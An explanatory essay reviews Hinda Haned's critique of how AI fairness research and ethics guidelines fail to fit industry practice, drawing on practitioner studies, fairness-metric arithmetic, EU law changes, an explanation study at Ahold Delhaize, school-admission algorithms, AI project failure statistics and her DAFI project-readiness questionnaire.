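# Hinda Haned on the gap between AI ethics principles and industry practice

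## What Haned argues, and where

Hinda Haned is a data scientist and a professor at the University of Amsterdam who writes and speaks about why AI projects disappoint the organisations that adopt them. She argues that researchers design and test methods for fair AI under conditions that most companies and public bodies do not have. In her view, guidelines and laws on AI concentrate on preventing harm and leave the question of whether a system works until last, while organisations buy or build AI expecting more than their data, staff and processes can deliver. She wants organisations to check projects earlier and to involve the people who will use a system in its design.

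Ethics principles are general commitments, such as fairness, transparency and accountability, that come without a procedure for meeting them. Responsible AI means the practices, guidelines and tools for making AI systems trustworthy, safe and respectful of people's rights. A practitioner builds, buys or runs AI systems inside an organisation. Stakeholders are the wider group of people who commission, use or oversee a system, or are affected by its results.

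### Career and interests

Haned trained as a statistician and received her doctorate from the University of Lyon in 2010. She then spent five years at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, where she built statistical models and open-source software for interpreting complex DNA profiles (University of Amsterdam, 2018). In 2015 she joined the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize as lead data scientist, and in 2018 she became its principal scientist. That year she also became a professor "by special appointment" at the University of Amsterdam, which in the Netherlands means that an outside body established her chair. The university's announcement, *Hinda Haned professor by special appointment of Data Science* (2018), names that body as the Béta Plus Foundation. Such professors usually keep a job elsewhere, and Haned stayed at Ahold Delhaize. An undated speaker biography, TU Wien's *Hinda Haned*, also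 describes her as leading data analytics projects at the drug manufacturer Janssen Biologics in Leiden.

Haned later became one of three directors of the Civic AI Lab, a collaboration between the City of Amsterdam, the Dutch interior ministry and the city's two universities. Five doctoral students there study AI in education, welfare, the environment, mobility and health, according to the *Civic AI Lab* page of ICAI, the Dutch research network to which the lab belongs. Most ICAI labs work on industrial problems, but Sennay Ghebreab, a fellow director, told Silicon Canals that the Civic AI Lab does not develop technology for financial gain. Haned has therefore seen AI projects from the public sector's side as well as a retailer's.

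She also founded Owls & Arrows, which sells data science consultancy and algorithmic auditing, according to *Hinda Haned*, a short profile by the think tank Bruegel. An algorithmic audit is a structured check of a system against stated criteria, carried out by the system's owner or an outside party. How much auditing the company did in its early days is unclear. In *From Research to Application In Data Science Teams*, a talk to entrepreneurs, Haned (2022) described a product "focused on algorithmic auditing", then said that she "(actually)" helped organisations arrange their data teams, worked out what they needed to get value from data, and taught.

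Either way, Haned has a commercial interest in the remedy. A consultant who sells audits and project checks does better when managers believe that their AI projects are likely to fail, and by 2023 Haned was telling audiences to audit and monitor their systems. That is a reason to ask for evidence from someone other than Haned. It is not much of a reason to reject the diagnosis, because she had published the part about fairness research by 2020, while she worked for Ahold Delhaize. (That job carried an interest of its own. A company that runs predictive models loses nothing when people hear that fairness corrections are hard to apply.)

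### From fairness research to AI that does not work

Four sources carry the argument, three talks and an essay, and the complaint changes a good deal between the first and the last.

Haned gave her inaugural lecture on 16 October 2019. According to an advance notice from Amsterdam Data Science, a local research and business network, its thesis was that data science faces fundamental challenges in practice, and that the best way to tackle them is to put end-users, such as citizens, customers, doctors and policy makers, at the centre of the process. In the slides, *Fair, Transparent and Accountable Data Science* (Haned, 2019), she turned three familiar principles into research questions. For transparency, she asked how to give people explanations they can act on; for fairness, how to avoid biased conclusions; and for accountability, how to evaluate potential harms and give people some recourse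 against them.

This was still a programme for researchers. Haned's stated objective was to develop transparent, fair and actionable algorithms without losing usefulness or performance. But she already questioned whom the research served, quoting a warning from Tim Miller and colleagues that AI researchers mostly build explanation tools for themselves rather than for the intended users. A slide on "practical limitations" listed obstacles to fairness work, including stakeholder goals that conflict with fairness. The question of what practitioners "(really) need" appeared on another slide, next to the names of two colleagues, Aysenur Bilgin and Fatih Turkmen.

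Eight months later, Haned and Bilgin gave part of an answer in a short essay, *A Practitioner’s Perspective on Fairness in AI*, dated 19 June 2020. Both worked in research and industry; Bilgin was at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, and at the company VIQTOR DAVIS. Haned and Bilgin grant that researchers have produced algorithms that satisfy a chosen definition of fairness, frameworks for good practice and free tools for detecting bias. But they object that researchers tested these tools "under unrealistic scenarios", on public datasets that record gender, ethnicity or age, which practitioners often do not have or cannot use.

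The essay makes three proposals. Companies and universities should exchange realistic data in ways that protect confidentiality. Developers should get incentives to work on real problems, for instance through "bias bounties", which pay people for finding bias in a system, as software firms pay for finding security flaws. Technical teams should talk openly with stakeholders for as long as a system is in use. The essay closes with a wish to bridge "the gap between theory and practice".

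The authors draw on their experience as working data scientists and cite no survey or case study. Their experience is decent evidence for the narrow point, since two people who do the job are well placed to know which data they lack, but it doesn't show how common the problem is across industries. In a footnote, they set aside the larger objection that correcting an algorithm does nothing about the social conditions that produced the bias.

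Part of that larger objection returned soon afterwards, in a public conversation between Haned and Ghebreab on 26 February 2021, announced as *Humane Conversations*. They planned to argue that better debiasing algorithms are not the only solution worth pursuing. According to the abstract in AI4Europe's *Understanding and mitigating bias in AI automated systems*, the fundamental question is whether anyone should design and deploy such potentially biased systems in the first place. The concern is still bias, but the focus has shifted from how to repair a model to the earlier decision of whether to start the project, which is also the subject of the later talks.

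Haned's argument also changed with her audience. In her 2022 talk to entrepreneurs, she said she was motivated by a gap "between expectations and reality" in how businesses use data science. Her example was a senior executive, presumably half invented ("Robert X, SVP of stuff"), who hands over the data, asks the data scientists to put it in their "magical box" and says he will be back for the results. She listed what he had skipped: a business question, usable data, staff, infrastructure, knowledge of the field, and legal limits. The slides do not mention fairness.

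In *Your AI is not as useful as you think*, dated 20 April 2023, Haned (2023) defines "AI saviorism" as the belief that AI systems can solve societal challenges, held without regard for the "technical, societal, economic and domain-specific constraints that make them unusable in practice". She builds on a dictionary sense of "saviorism", the worldview in which some people are saviours and others need saving. The term describes people who start with a model and look for others to rescue with it, and who consider the circumstances of those others, such as a hospital's scanners or a school's records, only when the model fails there.

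Haned's main illustration is a 2021 review by Michael Roberts and colleagues of AI models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. The reviewers found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening and 62 after a quality check, and judged that none of the models in those 62 was of potential clinical use. This supports the talk's title less well than it might seem to, because these were research models built hurriedly during the pandemic, not products that an organisation had bought and found useless. The reviewers blamed flawed methods and biased data. The models also date from 2020, well before today's general-purpose systems, so the review doesn't show what AI can do now. It does show that a whole field can publish many papers on an urgent problem without producing a tool that a doctor could use, which is close to what Haned means by saviorism.

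In the same talk, Haned makes her sharpest remark about ethics guidelines, describing their approach as "Functionality as an afterthought". Functionality means whether a system does the job for which someone built or bought it. Her two examples of responsible AI are "Ethics Guidelines" and the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, which was still a draft in April 2023 and places the heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. She describes the approach as based on risk, focused on high-risk applications and concerned with avoiding or mitigating harm and bias. Rules of this kind barely address a tool that is supposed to find new customers for a bank and never finds any. The tool wastes the bank's money, but it may discriminate against nobody and fall outside every high-risk category.

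Defenders of responsible AI might reply that this complaint goes too far, and Haned's own later slides support them. A year later, she summarised the field in four principles. Accountability means that AI systems "operate as expected", while safety and reliability mean that people test and monitor them. On those definitions, responsible AI already includes functionality. The remaining complaint is about order and emphasis: an organisation should ask whether a system can work before it asks how to make the system fair, because the project may end if it can't work.

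Haned gave that later talk, *Introducing DAFI* (Haned, 2024), on 2 April 2024. DAFI is the Data Analytics Functionality Index, her questionnaire and label for judging whether a data or AI project is likely to work. She repeated the 2022 line about expectations and reality almost word for word and added that recent developments in AI had made the gap worse. According to the abstract on the events site Meetup, the cause is a rush to keep up with the hype, which leaves organisations with poorly planned, unsuitable systems and little return on their money.

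Haned now stressed the organisation's own losses. She wrote that non-functional systems are the most common and most costly kind of failure for organisations, and that 80% of AI projects fail. The text of the slides gives no source for either claim. The percentage especially needs one because it depends on what counts as a failure, which could be a cancelled project, a system that missed its target, or one that nobody used.

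In the 2023 talk, Haned listed four causes of the problem, including "misalignment between research and business objectives", which is roughly the complaint in the 2020 essay. The 2024 list replaces that cause with "overhyped AI capabilities" and AI saviorism. In the 2020 essay, practitioners were the ones let down, because they lacked tools that fitted their work. By 2024, Haned put part of the blame on the people who commission and buy AI, for expecting too much of it, and the remedy was a check they could run themselves. Fairness is still a principle, and a risk in one of the case studies, but it is not among the index's four criteria.

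At the end of the 2023 talk, Haned repeated the essay's three proposals in slightly different words, calling for realistic data, better incentives and direct contact between developers and stakeholders. In the 2019 lecture she had already put utility and feasibility, which became criteria of the index, next to fairness and accountability.

### How much the record supports

The three talks survive as slides, which leave out most of what Haned said. For example, they give only the phrase "Functionality as an afterthought," which Haned may have defended at length or softened when speaking.

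None of the four sources contains the claim that ethics principles rarely become industry practice. Haned and Bilgin wrote about theory and practice, and Haned later wrote about expectations and reality. The broader claim is a fair reading of what they wrote, but it covers several different situations. A company might publish principles and ignore them. It might try to follow them and find that the available tools do not fit its data, as the 2020 essay describes. Or it might follow them and end up with a harmless system that does nothing useful, which is the worry in the 2023 talk. Haned offers no evidence in any of the four sources about companies that simply ignore their principles, which is probably the situation most people would think of first.

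The rest of the public record does not supply what is missing either. Bruegel lists Haned for its Annual Meetings of 6 and 7 September 2023, but the listing includes no remarks by her. The April 2024 talk appears to be her latest public statement of the argument, with none found from 2025 or 2026.

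## Why fairness metrics are hard to apply at work

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups. To compute one, a data scientist needs to know which group each person belongs to and, for many metrics, what the right decision about that person would have been. The researchers who design these metrics usually know both, but according to the 2020 essay, practitioners often know neither.

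### The case in the 2020 essay

Bilgin and Haned start with the data researchers use to test their tools. Their examples are COMPAS, a dataset about American defendants and their risk of reoffending, and a set of German credit records. Both include sensitive attributes, such as gender, ethnicity or age, on which the law restricts discrimination. Researchers can therefore find bias easily by checking whether outcomes vary with an attribute such as ethnicity. They can then alter the data or constrain the model until outcomes vary less.

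In a company, legal and confidentiality rules keep attributes such as ethnicity out of the modelling, but features that correlate with them stay in. A postcode may track ethnicity closely enough for a model to discriminate indirectly, and a team with no ethnicity data can't detect the correlation or correct for it. Bilgin and Haned conclude that applying fairness corrections to real models is difficult and "sometimes impossible".

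Testing for fairness also requires a ground truth, the correct outcome to compare a prediction with. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether those it rejected would have. A model that passes every test at launch may still do harm later, so Bilgin and Haned want its long-term effects studied. Haned had already listed the lack of such monitoring in her 2019 lecture as one reason evaluation is hard.

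In the lecture, Haned also described two obstacles that more data would not remove. First, stakeholders may have goals that conflict with fairness. For example, a retailer that sends discounts to its most profitable customers may not want to distribute them evenly. Second, fairness is "a political construct: someone decides". Haned's own principle was to avoid bias even where the data support it, so as not to perpetuate existing discrimination. Many people would reject that principle, and data cannot settle the disagreement.

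### Two metrics and what they cost

Let Ŷ = 1 stand for a positive decision, such as a loan, Y = 1 for a person who merits it, and A for the person's group. Statistical parity, the metric in Haned's lecture, means that each group receives the positive decision at the same rate (the vertical bar reads "given"):

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity compares only the people who merit the positive decision:

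P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

A company without ground truth can compute statistical parity but not equal opportunity, because only the equal opportunity formula contains Y. A company without sensitive attributes can compute neither.

Haned's slides show one group in which 80% have a positive outcome and another in which 20% do. With 100 people in each group, a perfect classifier selects 80 from the first and 20 from the second. This satisfies equal opportunity but fails statistical parity badly. Haned then shows an intervention that selects 50% of each group and asks what is lost. Even if the system still picks deserving people first, it now wrongly rejects 30 people in the first group and wrongly accepts 30 in the second. These 60 errors in 200 decisions reduce accuracy from 100% to 70%. The intervention achieves statistical parity but violates equal opportunity, because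 it selects all 20 deserving people in the second group but only 50 of the 80, or 62.5%, in the first.

| Selected in each group | Accuracy | Deserving people selected | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 20 | 100% | 100% and 100% | no | yes |
| 50 and 50 | 70% | 62.5% and 100% | yes | no |
| 80 and 80 | 70% | 100% and 100% | yes | yes |

Any common selection rate between 20% and 80%, not just 50%, produces exactly 60 errors, because selecting one more person from each group removes one wrongful rejection in the first and adds one wrongful acceptance in the second. At 80%, both metrics hold and all 60 errors are bad loans, so the bank bears the losses. At 20%, all 60 errors are deserving people in the first group who are refused loans. Whoever sets the rate therefore decides how many errors are bad loans and how many are wrongful rejections, though a bank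 with money for only 100 loans can't select 80 people from each group.

All of these figures assume that the recorded outcomes are correct. Often the records only show what earlier managers decided, which makes the calculated loss of accuracy misleading. Suppose that 50 people in each group merit a job, but managers used to favour 30 undeserving people in the first group and overlook 30 deserving people in the second. The records would again show 80 and 20. A classifier that matched them perfectly would be wrong about 60 people, and it would select all the deserving people in the first group but only 40% of those in the second. A classifier that selected 50 people from each group could be right about everybody.

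Statistical parity could also make the selection less accurate, because it fixes how many people a system selects but not which ones. If the model learned only from the biased records, it may have no way to find the 30 people whom the managers overlooked. Choosing at random among people with the same record, it would select about 31 of the 50 deserving people in each group. The groups would fare equally, but true accuracy would be 62.5%, worse than before. The company couldn't see this, because accuracy measured against its own records falls from 100% to 70% whether or not the model finds the overlooked people.

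Whether a fairness metric is suitable depends on the decision, the harm and the data. In cancer screening, the main harm is a missed case, and later diagnoses reveal many of those the system missed, so equal opportunity makes sense. With job adverts, the harm is not being shown the advert. Nobody has a record of who "merited" seeing it, so statistical parity is the more natural choice. For a hiring model trained on managers' past choices, I would trust neither metric until someone had looked into how the managers chose.

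### What practitioners run into

Before Bilgin and Haned wrote, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners, for *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Many interviewees could get data on sensitive attributes only at a coarse level, such as a whole school or region, or not at all. Of the survey respondents who were asked, 70% said that tools for checking fairness without individual-level data would be very or extremely useful. One hiring team had built a model, the "SETHtimator", to guess sex and ethnicity from names and IP addresses, but decided not to use it because it was buggy.

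The same survey found that many teams give fairness little priority, an obstacle the essay mostly leaves out. Only 21% of respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority or more, and 36% said it gave fairness none. People who answer a survey about fairness probably care about it more than most, so the true share of indifferent teams may well be higher. Holstein and colleagues also found that teams preferred to fix the data rather than the model. Among respondents whose teams had tried to correct a fairness problem, 73% had collected more training data, whereas researchers mostly treated the dataset as fixed.

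Practitioners also make mistakes when they do have the data. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, asked 11 practitioners to build a model for allocating tutoring to Portuguese secondary school students. The participants then tried two free toolkits, IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, while thinking aloud. The data included each student's sex and family background. Seven participants tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring features such as sex, but none of them considered whether other features might act as proxies for those features. Such proxies can lead to the indirect discrimination that Bilgin and Haned warn about, though here the practitioners had the sensitive data and chose not to use it.

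The toolkits also shaped how participants defined the problem. Of the seven who had set out to predict a number, five switched to classification because the toolkits supported it better. In the talk *Defining and mitigating algorithmic bias*, Haned (2021) had complained that researchers had developed correction algorithms only for classification. Most participants copied example code, and only one thought through what the choice of metric or sensitive feature implied. All the participants were new to the toolkits and had about an hour, so some of this was due to haste. But haste is normal at work too. In a separate survey by Deng and colleagues, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest available fix for a fairness problem.

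Recent interviews suggest that practitioners still have the same basic complaints. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos spoke to 26 practitioners across 23 countries, who described unclear definitions of fairness, little support for metrics and tight deadlines. Their teams often gave fairness lower priority than model performance, delivery dates and missing features.

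American lenders are a harder test of the essay, because the law has forbidden them to discriminate for nearly 50 years and they have used models for most of that time. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors in the field. Outside mortgages, lenders generally don't have customers' self-reported race, so they estimate it from surnames and addresses, with a method that a regulator's white paper had indicated they could use. This is the best evidence against "sometimes impossible", because banks routinely do what the SETHtimator team gave up on. But the estimates introduce their own errors. Lenders also have no comparable method for most other characteristics, such as disability, and having an accepted workaround gives them a reason never to ask people directly.

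Even lenders that found a way around the missing data have no agreed fairness metric. Some compare approval rates between groups. One institution compares a model's predictions with the historic default rates of black and white borrowers, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't widen the gap between them. As the hiring example shows, this comparison is only as reliable as the historic data. Lenders also have to monitor more groups than researchers typically do (one interviewee described a two-by-seven grid), and closing all the gaps at once may be very hard.

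When lenders find a disparity, many look for a model that reduces it and performs about as well. The business side decides how much performance to give up, and often accepts no loss. One interviewee had heard modellers argue that "a .000001 change in the AUC", a standard measure of how well a model separates good and bad borrowers, was meaningful. Another pointed out that companies let a model degrade by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, and asked why they could not accept the same loss to reduce disparity. That makes the refusal hard to explain as a technical limit. Black and colleagues interviewed nobody from smaller lenders and collected their data before the latest cuts to federal enforcement, so practice at many American lenders may now be weaker than they describe.

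### Generative AI

Statistical parity is calculated by counting yes-or-no decisions about people. It can't measure the harm done when a chatbot writes something demeaning about an ethnic group, because the chatbot hasn't made a decision about anyone. Researchers call this a representational harm, and Haned's 2019 lecture already distinguished it from harms of allocation, such as unfairly refusing someone a job.

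For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on large language models. All 12 had rejected public datasets, benchmarks or tools because they were not specific enough to their product, and many had built tests from their company's own data instead. Half were uncomfortable using public benchmarks under any circumstances, since a model may have trained on the test questions. Others couldn't interpret the results. One said that "you end up with a number" and then have to work out when that number indicates a problem.

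Twelve interviews from the summer of 2024 can't show how common these difficulties are. But the more recent *Position* (2026) also suggests that fairness is hard to measure, arguing that the same generative model can be judged fair under one test procedure and unfair under another. If that is right, a company can't yet tell whether a fix has made its chatbot fairer or only improved its test results. The essay's objection to unrealistic testing seems to apply to chatbots at least as well as it did to credit models, although missing data on sensitive attributes is no longer the main reason.

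### What EU law now allows

The legal part of the essay's complaint is now weaker in Europe. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It concerns what data protection law calls special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions or health. The stricter rules for special categories never covered gender and age, two of the essay's three examples, though ordinary data protection law does.

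Originally the Act let only the providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that develop them, use special-category data to look for bias. A new Article 4a extends this to organisations that deploy high-risk systems and to the providers and deployers of other AI systems. The conditions are strict:

- The use must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be unable to do the job.
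- The organisation must restrict re-use, protect the data (for instance by pseudonymising them) and control who has access.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why it needed them.

For the newly included organisations this is only a permission, and the article expressly creates no duty to test. Providers of high-risk systems do have a duty to look for bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), that duty starts on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The permission also doesn't supply any data, so a retailer that has never asked its customers about ethnicity would have to start asking, or estimate it as American lenders do, and then justify doing so.

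### The three remedies

The first remedy that Bilgin and Haned propose, an exchange of realistic data, addresses a real problem. Simson's thesis on machine learning also describes problematic data practices in fairness research, and offers a new corpus of datasets. But getting data out of companies is difficult. Many people whom Holstein and colleagues approached declined even to be interviewed, because they feared bad press or revealing trade secrets. Article 4a now adds a legal obstacle, since a company that uses special-category data under it may not pass them on. Companies can share synthetic or anonymised data instead, but these may lose some of the realism that the exchange is meant to provide. Language models present a further problem, because developers may train on a test set once it is public.

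Bias bounties look better suited to generative AI than to the credit and welfare models that Bilgin and Haned had in mind, because anyone can probe a public chatbot but few people can query a bank's internal scoring model. Companies need the reports a bounty would bring in. One engineer told Holstein and colleagues that a team learns of a fairness problem when "someone raises hell online", and a manager said that a hundred examples of the same failure would make it much easier to get colleagues to fix it. The comparison with software security is imperfect, though, since people mostly agree on what a security hole is, whereas someone at the company would have to decide what counts as bias before paying out.

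The case for open communication between technical teams and stakeholders is the strongest of the three. At many American lenders, the people who build a model are not allowed to see the results of its fairness tests, because the company fears that they would use race in the model. One engineer told Black and colleagues that modellers "would just be told to change the model" without knowing how. Some lenders have begun to loosen this separation. Communication has limits too, since the same engineer said that executives can ignore the fairness team's advice.

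None of these remedies answers the objection that Bilgin and Haned concede in their footnote, that correcting a model leaves the social cause of the bias in place. It is reasonable to accept that a data scientist can't remove that cause, but it still matters for the choice of metric, because the corrected output looks equally fair whatever the cause. If the gap between 80% and 20% comes from biased record-keeping, selecting more people from the second group may correct a mistake. If it comes from real differences in income, the same correction gives loans to people who can't repay them, and they end up in debt with a worse credit record.

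Teams also tend to ask late whether they should build the system at all, a question Haned was raising by 2021. She observed that year that, in most cases, teams try to reduce bias only after they have built the system and people have used it to make decisions.

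## Explanations for users and checks on projects

Haned has tried to apply her argument in two ways. At Ahold Delhaize, she and two university colleagues designed explanations for people who had to decide whether to rely on a sales forecast. Later, as a consultant, she wrote a questionnaire that managers can fill in before they fund an AI project.

### Explaining a bad sales forecast

Ahold Delhaize forecast its sales with simple models that extrapolate from past figures. Its data scientists wanted to switch to a more accurate model with more than 40 inputs, but users saw it as a black box with counter-intuitive results, as Haned recounted in her 2019 lecture. Psychologists had also found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. In *Why Does My Model Fail?*, Lucic, Haned and de Rijke (2020) therefore tested whether explaining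 the new model's worst errors would make users trust it more.

Their method, Monte Carlo Bounds for Reasonable Predictions (MC-BRP), contrasts a forecast that went badly wrong with versions of it that would have been acceptable:

1. The researchers call an error large if it exceeds Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where a quarter of the model's errors lie below Q1 and three quarters lie below Q3. About 4% of forecasts had a large error.
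2. For each of these forecasts, an existing tool called LIME picks out the five inputs that influenced it most.
3. The computer replaces the value of one input with a random value from the range that is normal among acceptable forecasts, then runs the model again. It does this 10,000 times for each input.
4. It keeps the versions whose new forecast comes close enough to the actual sales. The "reasonable range" for an input is its mean in those versions, plus or minus one standard deviation (a measure of spread).

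One row of Haned's lecture slides shows a value of 9,628 and a reasonable range of 4,140 to 6,565. The paper identifies this input as total contract hours, presumably those of a store's staff. The middle of the range is about 5,350 and the standard deviation is about 1,210, so this store is roughly three and a half standard deviations above the middle. The row also shows that the forecast rises with contract hours, which suggests that the model's forecast was too high.

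The explanation works only once the actual sales are known, because step 4 uses them. Unusual inputs are also a weak sign of a bad forecast. All five values fell outside their ranges for 48% of the large errors, but also for 24% of the acceptable forecasts. Because large errors are rare, about 12 in every 13 forecasts with five unusual inputs were acceptable.

### What the users made of it

The study had 75 participants, some from Ahold Delhaize (data scientists, human resource strategists and senior executives) and the rest from the University of Amsterdam. The 44 people in the treatment group saw MC-BRP explanations, and the 31 in the control group saw none. Everyone took a short tutorial, looked at a chart of predicted against actual sales, and rated four statements about the model. They rated the same statements again at the end.

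In two practical tasks, participants in the treatment group used a store's inputs and the explanation to judge whether the forecast had a large error. In each task 84.1% were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a third task, they had to say how the inputs would need to change to give a reasonable forecast, and 75% were right. The control group did not attempt these tasks, so the scores show that people can interpret the explanations but not how much the explanations improve their performance.

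By the end, the treatment group agreed significantly more that they understood why the model makes large errors. But Lucic and colleagues found no significant difference in whether people trusted the model, would support using it or thought its outputs mostly reasonable. The study was small and could have missed a modest effect. The researchers also recruited the treatment group before the control group rather than assigning people at random, although the two groups started with similar attitudes.

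It isn't obvious that trust should have risen, since someone who learns that the model's forecasts are too high for stores with unusually long contract hours has a reason to distrust it for those stores. An explanation that made people trust a model regardless of its quality would be dangerous. A better test would be whether users rely on good forecasts and override bad ones, which this study did not measure.

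The most useful result for Haned's wider argument is that, within the treatment group, the university researchers were significantly more willing than the Ahold Delhaize staff to trust the model and support its use. Most of the staff were neutral about trusting it. A team that tested the method only on university colleagues would have been too optimistic about its intended users. The group included only about 23 staff, so I would not rely on the size of the difference.

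Involving users also improved the research. Test users at the company could not make sense of questions based on LIME's explanations. LIME picked nearly the same inputs for large errors as for acceptable forecasts, so the team dropped it as a comparison. But these users were judging a method that researchers had already chosen. They had complained that they could not understand the model, yet they were no keener to use it even after the researchers helped them understand its errors.

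Haned concluded in the lecture that "Explanations are not enough" and added that a user might ask, "How can I change the outcomes?" She answered with counterfactuals, which describe the smallest change to an input that would produce a chosen prediction. In her example, the model forecasts 5,000 transactions next week and the user wants 4,000. Stopping free weekend delivery would bring the forecast below 4,000.

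A counterfactual gives the user something to do, but it shows how to change the forecast, and actual sales may not follow. If a store cut its staff's contract hours, the model would forecast lower sales, yet the same customers might still come. The lecture reports no test of whether counterfactuals make people more willing to use a model. Haned's later work, listed on her research page *Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI*, includes RETRO-VIZ, a 2021 method that estimates how trustworthy a single prediction is and shows the user why.

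### Involving parents in school admissions

The Civic AI Lab, where Haned was a director, involved people earlier in its work on secondary school admissions in Amsterdam. Haned did not co-write the lab's main study of the admissions algorithm, which is called Deferred Acceptance. Pupils apply to their first choice, each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, and the rest apply to their next choice until everyone has a place. Amsterdam's schools do not rank pupils, so random lottery numbers set the priorities. Most pupils get one of their top choices, but a few with bad numbers have been placed at their 18th choice.

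*Strategic Manipulation of Preferences in the Rank Minimization Mechanism* (Tasnim, Weesie and colleagues, 2024) studied rank minimization, an alternative to Deferred Acceptance that makes the average rank of pupils' assigned schools as good as possible. It will give one pupil their second choice instead of their first if that gets another pupil their third choice instead of their tenth. Families can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, but in the lab's simulations, rank minimization did about as well as Deferred Acceptance or better in 14 of 16 scenarios, even with families who misreported.

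During that study, OCO, a non-profit that advises Amsterdam parents about schools, approached the researchers and told them that poorer parents struggle to put together a complete list of schools, and that social inequalities would persist whichever algorithm the city used. The lab then worked with OCO on a survey about when parents would misreport their preferences. Parents from marginalised communities expressed anxiety, distrust and confusion about the process. These findings could not have come from a simulation, and they changed what the researchers studied next.

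It did not change the admissions system, and the city was still using Deferred Acceptance five years into the lab's work. Parents told the lab that other algorithms deserved at least a public discussion, while senior academics and policymakers mostly thought them too risky to try.

The officials' caution has some support. In *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026) had 324 parents compete for places at seven imaginary schools, with £55 for getting their first choice. Under rank minimisation, the average parent got a school ranked 2.35, compared with 2.84 under Deferred Acceptance, and the worst-off parent also did better. But half the participants had "justified envy", meaning they preferred a school that had a free seat or had admitted someone with lower priority. Only about a quarter of parents reported their preferences truthfully under either system. Misreporting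 rarely changed the result under Deferred Acceptance, but significantly more parents hurt their own results by misreporting under rank minimisation.

Justified envy seems less serious in Amsterdam than in a city that gives priority to siblings or neighbours, because the pupil with higher priority only drew a better lottery number. Self-inflicted harm is a stronger objection, especially if confused parents suffer most. Consulting parents can't settle this trade-off, but both problems affect them, so their view should count for something.

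### How often AI projects fail

Haned's questionnaire, DAFI, starts from the earlier question of whether the organisation should run the project at all. Haned took much of the motivation for it from *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues. They argue that deployed AI systems often do not work, and that people concerned with "ethical" deployment often do not ask whether a system provides any benefit. Haned's remark about functionality as an afterthought is the same complaint.

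Raji and colleagues divide the failures into four types. In the first, a system is given an impossible task. Engineering failures include poor design and missing safety features. Post-deployment failures happen when a system meets conditions or attacks its developers did not prepare for. Communication failures include overstated claims about what a product can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprinted this taxonomy in its discussion of general-purpose AI, so functionality was getting somewhat more attention by then.

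Haned's other evidence is the COVID-19 imaging review, *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020). How the reviewed models failed matters for DAFI. Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed* gives the example of a model that could do little more than tell children from adults, because children were much less likely to have the disease. Another study, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that models built in the usual way owed most of their performance to such shortcuts, partly because developers had taken the positive and negative images from separate datasets. The study warned that even testing on outside data might not expose the problem.

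The 80% failure rate that Haned gave without a source in her 2024 talk was already in circulation. A few months earlier, Bojinov (2023) had written in *Keep Your AI Projects on Track* that "some estimates" put the rate "as high as 80%", but Haned's slide omits that qualification. The research institute RAND also used the figure after Haned's talk, but it was citing other research, according to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* The original count of failed projects, if there was one, is hard to find.

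The similar claim that 85% of AI projects fail probably began as a misreading. According to Packt's *Avoiding AI failure*, the research firm Gartner predicted in 2018 that 85% of AI projects would deliver "erroneous outcomes" through 2022 because of bias in data, algorithms or teams. This was a forecast, and a project can produce some erroneous outcomes without failing.

Newer figures depend heavily on how failure is defined. Gartner (2026) surveyed 782 leaders in IT infrastructure and operations and found that 28% of AI use cases fully succeeded while 20% failed outright. The failure rate is therefore 20% or 72%, depending on whether the cases in between count as failures. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* counts generative AI projects that organisations abandoned after a proof of concept, but dropping a bad idea after a cheap trial may be good management, which DAFI is supposed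 to encourage.

The best-known recent figure, that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, is even less reliable. Robert Wiblin points out that 80% of the companies in the underlying survey had never piloted a custom AI tool, and that a quarter of the 20% that had reported success. Those successes make up 5% of all the companies surveyed, and most of the other 95% never ran a pilot.

Haned should drop the 80% figure, which her case doesn't need. A short questionnaire is worth filling in even if only one project in five fails outright.

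### The DAFI questionnaire

Haned compares DAFI to Nutri-Score, the European label that grades food by its nutritional value. The user answers questions under four indicators, and the project receives one of three labels: "High potential project", "Moderate potential, requires scoping and preparation", or "High risk project, consider parking or postponing". The 2023 slides list 22 questions. The last column below shows the "yes" answers for an invented project.

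| Indicator | What it checks | Sample question | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | How well the organisation has defined the business question | Is the project mapped to a clear KPI? | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Feasibility | Whether the organisation can carry out the project | Is the required data readily available? | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Measurability | Whether the results can lead to action | Will it be possible to measure the tool's impact? | 1/3 = 0.33 |
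| Verifiability | Whether anyone can check the system | Can the outcomes be verified against a ground truth? | 2/6 = 0.33 |

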